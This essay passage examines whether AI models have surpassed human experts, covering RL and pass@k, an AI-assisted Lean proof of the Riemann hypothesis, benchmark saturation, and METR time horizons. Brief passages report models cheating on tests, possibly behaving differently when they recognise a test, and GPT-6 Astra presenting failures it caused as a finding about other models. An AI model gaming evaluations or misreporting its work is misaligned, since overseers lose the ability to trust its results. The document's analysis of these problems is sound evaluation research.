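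Choosing four per cent of the tokens is still a lot of help. The joint solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 in each, and it read all the preceding text before each choice. A grandmaster who corrected two of a beginner's 50 moves might well win them the game. The experiment shows that training changed a small share of decisions and that those decisions accounted for most of the gain, but not that the base model could never have made them.

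Within 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the two together 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not quite. Zhang and colleagues infer that useful choices can be kept while losing less variety, and that a trained model's own pass@256 may understate the value of what it learned.

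### How far pass@k measures ability

A model can get a right answer by luck, and the chance of this rises with the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed among them at random would be right at least once on about 23% of problems with 256 attempts each, and on about 64% with 1,024. Real models don't guess evenly, but luck may explain some of the problems that base models solve only after many attempts.

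Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also overtook their trained versions on programming problems, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, although the AIME check covered only six problems per model.

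A second difficulty is that almost any solution has some probability. With enough attempts, even a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct proof, so ability can't just mean producing a correct answer within some number of attempts, k. A solution that appears once in a million attempts has little practical value, because at 6,500 tokens each, those attempts would take 6.5 billion tokens, and somebody would still need a reliable way to find the right one. Yue and colleagues used at most about a thousand attempts in their comparisons, which is feasible for an important problem with a good verifier but useless for an ordinary question without one.

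The difference between reliability and ability becomes less clear on long tasks, because making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems that it could not solve in practice before. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each decision to 95%, the model will succeed about 8% of the time without having learned any new step.

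In Yang's closest look at what training adds, a language model acting as a reader identified 26 decisive steps in 28 problems where the trained model was right more often for a substantive reason. All 26 also appeared somewhere in the base model's attempts. But a new proof may consist entirely of steps that mathematicians already use, in an order nobody has tried. A model limited to familiar steps could therefore still surpass the best expert in a field if it combined them reliably enough over a long enough argument.

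The experiments were also small, which is another reason for caution. The largest model in these studies has 32 billion weights, a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-AI's larger model. Most training runs lasted a few hundred steps, often on mathematics alone. Yang found somewhat more reach in four of the five models with at least 7 billion weights, but part of the increase came from how the checker treated the format of their answers. Although these results are good evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning on small models, they are only weak evidence on whether the leading models face a ceiling.

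### When no attempt succeeds

Whatever its size, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so it learns least from the problems that would most extend its ability. Training can also reinforce wrong reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a poor model sometimes reaches the right answer by wrong steps, and training then makes those steps more likely.

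Partial credit is one way to train a model on tasks it almost never completes. Suppose a program must pass five tests, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing each one. Only one attempt in 100,000 passes all five, but 41% pass at least one. Rewarding each test passed therefore gives the model something to learn from in almost every group of eight attempts, though the model may learn to pass only the easy tests.

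Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* with Q, a programming language used in finance that differs sharply from common ones. Their base model solved none of the test problems. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, it wrote valid Q code 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. The researchers trained another copy by showing it two worked examples before half of its early problems, and less often as training went on. This copy solved 26.3% of the test problems without seeing any examples during the test. The training examples came from a bank of only 50 programs, but they still gave the model outside information.

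Another option is to train on easier problems first, but gains on the training problems don't always extend to others. When Yang trained a model with 8 billion weights repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate rose from 10% to 28% on those problems but didn't improve on other hard ones. Hints like those of Shi and colleagues work only when the answer is already known.

A model can learn a little from failed attempts alone if the training method penalises them directly instead of comparing them with their group. Chen and colleagues did this in their runs on problems with no successes. Making the wrong solutions less likely makes other solutions more likely, and some of those may be right. This works best when a right solution is already fairly close to what the model tends to write.

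### A decisive test

A convincing experiment would use problems that were written after the base model's training data was collected and that a model can't solve by guessing, such as proving theorems for a proof checker or writing programs that must pass hidden tests. To test the base model fairly, researchers would give it enough room to finish its answers, a good prompt, the best opening words and a few worked examples. If it failed all 10,000 attempts at a problem, they could be 95% confident that its success rate on that problem was below about 0.03%. They would then train a copy using only a verifier's rewards, with no solutions from a teacher and none of the test problems. If the copy solved that problem in half of its attempts, training would have raised the success rate more than a thousandfold, far too much to be due to chance.

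If a model solves problems after reinforcement learning that the base model did not, researchers could investigate why by giving the base model the first part of a successful solution and checking whether it can supply the next step, repeating this at every stage. If it usually could, training had made a long chain of familiar steps reliable. If the base model almost never supplied one of the steps, even after thousands of attempts from the right starting point, training had added something that pre-training had not. Repeating the experiment with larger models and longer training runs would show whether such steps become more common. Either kind of gain could take a model past its old practical limit, but only finding such a step would show that reinforcement learning can supply what the model did not learn by imitation.

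## Testing whether a model has passed human experts

Pass@k can show that a model has improved on its earlier version, but not that it has surpassed human experts. That requires comparing the model with experts, and the judge may know less about the subject than the model does. A teacher can mark a pupil's sums by working out the answers first, but nobody could have marked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way before November 2026, because nobody had a proof.

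### How to judge a model that may know more than the judge

One solution is to use problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. The model can't have copied an answer that nobody had, and if it solves the problem, it has done something those experts couldn't. How much a success means depends on how hard people tried and on whether the developer also reports the model's failures. If a model attempts 10,000 open problems and solves 100, the developer can announce 100 discoveries without mentioning the other 9,900 attempts. Experts might also have solved many of the 100 if they had spent a few weeks on each. Problems that people named as a test in advance are better evidence, because nobody chose them for being easy for AI.

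If a computer can check an answer, a judge can rely on it without understanding it. A proof checker, for example, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, whoever wrote it. But it doesn't measure difficulty, and it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture. The check is therefore most informative on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve.

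Researchers can judge forecasts and designs by their results. The main difficulty is luck. Suppose a model picks the winner in 65% of close elections and the best expert in 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 elections, the expert would still do at least as well as the model about a quarter of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take about 750 elections. Researchers also need human results for comparison. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with OpenAI's GPT-6.2, about 11%, attached to their targets in laboratory tests. To learn whether the model designs proteins better than experts do, researchers would have to test the experts' designs for the same targets.

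Much professional work, such as legal advice, reports and graphic design, cannot be checked against an answer key or a later event. Experts can instead compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, but their judgement is limited by what they know. If a model makes a correct diagnosis that most doctors would miss, a panel of doctors will probably mark it down. Judges may also favour polished writing. Blind comparison is therefore better at showing that a model has reached the experts' level than that it has passed it.

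### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum converges only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to other values in a standard way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

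These zeros control how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657:

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard estimate of it. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and the estimate is too high by 3,104. The formula's bound on the error at that point is about 92,000. Computers had already counted primes in ranges like this one, but the proof shows that the bound holds however large x is. Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used in a similar way to study primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7.

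The Riemann hypothesis was a good test because many people had worked on it and few expected AI to solve it soon. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

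According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, the one very hard part of the argument is proving an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes. The limit is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds for all x from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict that limit, so there are none. The zeros the hypothesis concerns come in mirror-image pairs across the line, so there are none to its left either.

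### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such proof, as Torres (2026) describes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four:

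- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same result.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent programs compared the theorem Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

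People had written and vetted the statement before the proof existed, so the model had no chance to substitute an easier one.

Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. One independent checker checked the full proof in about 28 minutes, while finding it had taken weeks. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

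On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein found that six checkers accepted it. A second edition of about 300,000 lines is easier to read.

The proof is correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to it with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, but relies on the Lean code for their proofs. People will need to do much more of this work before they can teach the proof or use its ideas elsewhere.

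### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the general approach, starting from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. That kind of argument uses repeated roots to put a much tighter limit on how many solutions can exist. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 can have up to 1,000 different roots, but at most 100 if each root occurs ten times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated roots, and finding one was a main obstacle.

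Claude suggested getting round this with theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift can serve as one more repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about 100,000 lifts when X is ten billion. In the announcement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude did something comparable dozens of times. He said he had "guided us to the right situation" before Claude outpaced him near the end. He also admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof.

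Nobody knows how far Alpöge or Claude would have got alone. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. To measure his contribution, researchers would have to give the same model to other number theorists and to people untrained in the subject, and see who found a proof. Other results suggest that AI doesn't always need an expert guide, though a model working with a specialist solved the hardest problem. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

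People may also have been closer to a proof than the long wait suggests. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that attempts to prove the same hypothesis in a different way. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

### A counterexample and a broken signature scheme

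The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, maps its axis to itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace.

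According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article on Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. The human role in finding this proof seems to have been smaller than Alpöge's. The paper is short enough for a specialist to read in full.

In July, another Anthropic model had found a flaw that cryptographers had missed in HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages and a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving the strength would reduce that to 2⁶⁴ steps, which is 18 billion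 billion times fewer. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Their withdrawal is strong evidence, because they knew the scheme well and had reason to defend it. But HAWK had survived only two years of expert review, a much weaker test than the 167 years mathematicians had spent on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Where people still do better

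The same generation of models does much worse at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of results across many benchmarks.

An earlier round of the same project used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important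 finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch's style.

Small gains in reliability could change these results quickly, as with long chains of reasoning. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 90% of the time would meet all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% each, it would meet all ten 90% of the time. Epoch has already dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try.

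Results on paid freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, together worth $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test first appeared. This score counts ties as successes, so it doesn't show how often the model did better.

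Some of the gaps are in things most people find easy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks. But when the writer asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, one struggled to copy the text and another made up the footnotes. The writer tried this in February, and newer agents may well manage it. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience, as people usually do, when they played the same complex board game repeatedly.

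No single model leads in every field either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 11 professional fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and answers "almost". That standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

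People also still choose most of the important questions. Riemann posed his hypothesis, for example, and generations of mathematicians decided that it mattered. Models can help choose them, but Hong and colleagues found that models were better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into workable experiments.

### Whether success carries over to fields without a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that they should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a huge amount of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works. He also argued this result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones because people had named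 the problem in advance.

Williams suggests that Yudkowsky could be wrong because the kind of intelligence that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's claim is about fields where developers can train a model against a reliable test, and a good wedding is hard to test for. Evidence from mathematics supports his claim, although training would take longer where tests are slow, as with clinical trials. If training needed 10,000 test results, 1,000 computers taking a minute over each could supply them in ten minutes, while two-year trials, run 1,000 at a time, would need 20 years.

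Williams doubts that skills carry over to fields without such a test. Hong and colleagues' results support this doubt, since models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge video, audio and design work, rose more than sixfold within a year. This shows that models can improve substantially at work that no proof checker can grade, though skill in mathematics may not have caused the gain. Some of it may come from better tools around the models or from training on similar work.

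### Whether individuals are the right comparison

A different objection is that human intelligence is collective. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation's tools and accumulated knowledge rather than in any one brain. On this view, beating an individual expert is little evidence that a model has surpassed human intelligence, because no individual could have produced modern mathematics alone.

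The 2026 proofs depend heavily on the work of many people. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof also relies on Mathlib, which many people built. In September, OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's separate work on that problem followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

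Human experts rely on earlier work too. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture has outdone other mathematicians, even though they all learned from the same books. A model's success against individuals therefore still counts, but the objection sets a higher standard, which is to outperform a whole research community that has the same literature.

Alpöge and Claude succeeded on the Riemann hypothesis after the mathematical community had failed for 167 years. But Alpöge belongs to that community, so this was a success for a person working with a model. A fairer test would give 100 open problems, chosen by a neutral panel, to many copies of a model working without guidance and to a large group of mathematicians working without AI. Both sides would get a year and the same budget. The test would also have to score how well each side chose new problems and explained its results, since a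 mathematical community does both.

### Which meanings of "surpass" models have met

Leading models have surpassed a typical person at many written and computer-based tasks, but not at everything a typical person can do. They have also outperformed the best expert in one field, at least at finding proofs in parts of mathematics. The invariant subspace result is the clearest case, because an AI model found the argument itself and computers checked it. People still choose most of the problems and have to work out what the longest proofs mean, so Yates's view that AI has overtaken people in mathematics as a whole is too strong.

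The results from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index are strong evidence that models don't yet meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Models are even further from meeting Good's standard, because they fail it if people remain better in a single field. No model has been shown to outperform a whole research community without human help, either.

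Even so, the successes show that models that start with human text and then learn in other ways can exceed human level on some tasks. They don't establish what imitation alone could achieve.

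## Telling a real plateau from the limit of the test

Leading models have passed the best experts at some tasks, but that doesn't show that they will keep improving. When scores stop rising from one model to the next, the models may have stopped improving, but the test may also lack questions hard enough to tell them apart, or the people marking it may be unable to recognise better work. Only a real plateau, where ability stops improving or improves much more slowly, would be evidence of a ceiling. Scores can also rise while ability stays the same, which can be mistaken for improvement.

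### How a test runs out

A standard way to model a test gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Suppose a test contains only questions of one difficulty, and a model's ability rises by one unit every year:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Score if 5% of the answer keys are wrong |
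|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

The model improves as much in the last year as in the first, but its score rises 23 points in the first year and only about one in the last. The test is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Errors in the answer key make this worse. A model three units above the hardest questions scores 95% on them, and a model five units above scores 99%. If the key is wrong for four questions in a hundred, the stronger model's score drops to about 95%, and most of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

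A test that is much too hard also hides improvement. A model that moves from five units below the questions to three units below gains only four percentage points. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that by July 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% to about 16%. That is a gain of two units on the logistic scale, the same as going from 50% to 88%. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

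The scores OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra show the difference between a real plateau and the limit of a test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, six models from three companies scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. Five of those models also took Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test of scientific work on a computer, and scored between 21.4% and 64.6%. Someone who saw only the GPQA scores might conclude that progress had stopped.

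Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws found in the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 5.5%. By the formula, the two models are 2.4 units apart on the new version. If both versions had the same slope, that gap would take a model from 78.5% to about 98% on the old one, leaving almost no room to measure a larger gap. Using recent flaws also guards against models having seen the older ones in training.

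Faulty questions can lower a test's ceiling by far more than 5%. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed that at most 10% of the problems had errors, and judged that another 20% were probably out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If right answers to a third of the original problems were marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 67%, and the test's errors explain part of the models' apparent limit.

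Models then saturated the hardest tier within months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it as recently as early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, failing one of about 40 problems.

### When scores rise and ability doesn't

Suppose 20 questions from a 100-question test leak into the training data of a model that would otherwise get half the questions right. If the model memorises those 20 answers, its score rises from 50% to 60%, although it is no better at anything else.

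Models can also cheat on tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that it detected many cases of this when testing GPT-5 before release. Even without cheating, passing a test can overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix problems in real software, that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

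That finding shows that the scores overstate ability, but it does not show that the upward trend is false. If maintainers rejected half of the passing fixes every year, real progress would have the same shape at a lower level. The trend is misleading only if the rejected share changes, for instance because developers train models specifically to pass such tests. Hong and colleagues note that this sometimes happens and compare it to teaching to the test. Models can also recognise some tests, so they may behave differently during them than in ordinary use.

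### Joining many tests into one scale

A single test can't measure further progress once models score near its maximum, so Epoch AI combines 41 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the difficulty of the tests can be compared using models that have taken several of them.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and 5% on a new one. By the formula, the new test is about three units harder. If model B scores 88% on the new test, it is two units above that test's difficulty and therefore five units above model A. Model B would have scored about 99% on the old test, which is too close to the maximum to measure its ability precisely.

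The full formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives each test a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both in ECI points. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope determines how quickly a test saturates. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model therefore has to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

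The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Among models not trained to do this, Epoch AI found a rise of 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best models' scores would rise from 50% to 95% in about a year on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, and in just over two and a half years on one with WeirdML's.

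Epoch fitted this trend to data from before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. Extended to late September, the line reaches 166, the same score Jaeho Lee reports for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong reports that two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index. The ECI therefore shows no sign of a plateau.

The index still depends on tests that the best models haven't saturated. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so it has to keep adding harder tests. The index is also too imprecise to show a short pause. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

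A single number can also hide a plateau in one field. Astra scored 170 on mathematics tests alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes the related objection that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty.

A more basic problem, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, is that we can't say progress is "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. This is a serious objection to claims that progress is slowing. If the longest task a model can do grows from one hour to two and then to three, progress is steady in hours but slowing if we count doublings. The objection has less force against claims that progress has stopped completely, because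 any scale that ranks models correctly would show that new models no longer rank above old ones.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR uses a scale that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 12 models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent takes, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

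The curve is the same logistic formula, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which makes β about 0.53. The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about eight seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

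The method also becomes unreliable for the most capable models. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Todd had guessed about 40 hours from other tests, but put the longest METR task at only 30. Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 40 hours and the same β as Opus 4.6. On a 30-hour task, the first would succeed 42% of the time and the second 54%. On ten such tasks, the second model, though much better, would solve only about one more, and that difference could easily be luck.

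METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's later figures, puts the doubling time for models of 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months and predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. METR's current tasks may be unable to show whether that happens, because models are already at the top of the reliable range. Commenters on the essay noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more steadily than the 50% horizon, and suspected that the recent 50% figures were noisy. A claim about a plateau or an acceleration is safer if it holds at both levels.

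*How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend's steadiness is nearly a product of the method. Because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost always continue the line. This is a good reason not to read much into the trend's smoothness. But a model that solved no more tasks than its predecessor would not continue the line, so the method could still show a plateau among models within the range it can measure.

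You can't tell from early data where a trend will level off, either. Two quantities could both start at 1 and almost double each year at first, with one heading for a limit of 100 and the other for 1,000. After three years they would be at about 7.5 and 7.9. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a curve that levels off: small differences in the data so far would produce very different limits.

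Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to look at other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends there but very different time horizons, so a halt in software would not by itself mean a halt everywhere.

### Judges who can't follow the work

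Better tests don't help if the judges can't recognise better answers. Suppose a panel of experts marks an answer right whenever it agrees with their own, and the panel is right on 90% of questions. A model that gives the same answers as the panel, mistakes included, scores 100%. If the next model answers every question correctly, it scores 90%, so the judges would report a decline even though the model had surpassed them.

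If judges look only for mistakes, a model's score stays at 100% once they can find none, even if the model keeps improving. A proof checker avoids this problem, so mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read, but most work has no such checker. METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, so judges still see faults that those tests miss.

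A model that has surpassed its judges can't reliably report whether it is still improving, because its report leaves out the mistakes it can't recognise. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and, on checking its work, recognises half of its 200 mistakes. It reports 900 right answers. Training on its own corrections removes the 100 mistakes it can recognise, so it now reports a perfect score with 100 mistakes left. A later version would still report a perfect score whether it had fixed 50 of those mistakes or made 50 new ones that it couldn't recognise.

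Real models are worse at this than the example assumes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work in which models often failed to correct an error even after being told where it was, and other work in which reflecting on an answer strengthened a false belief. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. Researchers can still test a particular model, because the proof only rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but the test has to include information that the model's own judgement lacks.

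### Measuring past the judges

Contradictions between a model's answers are one source of such information. If a model answers the same yes-or-no question differently when the wording changes, at least one answer is wrong, and a judge can see this without knowing which one is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 8% of such pairs must be wrong in at least 4% of those answers.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried this in 2023. They found that a chess program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that sometimes got worse over time. A model acting as a judge granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. In later work, Paleka and other colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

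If a model keeps contradicting itself less often after its test scores have levelled off, it is probably still improving. However, a model can be consistently wrong, as the failures of self-rewarded training showed. A forecaster can also make the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% by always giving each a 50% chance, which requires no knowledge of the events.

Head-to-head contests have no fixed top score, because the opponents improve too. In chess, the Elo rating system predicts the stronger player's share of the points from the difference in ratings, d:

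expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%. If each of five new versions of a program beats the one before it by that margin, the fifth is 1,000 points above the original. In a direct match against the original, the fifth version would score about 99.7%, which is too one-sided to measure the gap well. The closer matches between successive versions measure it easily.

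A contest needs a clear winner, though, and a win may show only that a player has found one opponent's weakness. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games, but human amateurs could beat the new program.

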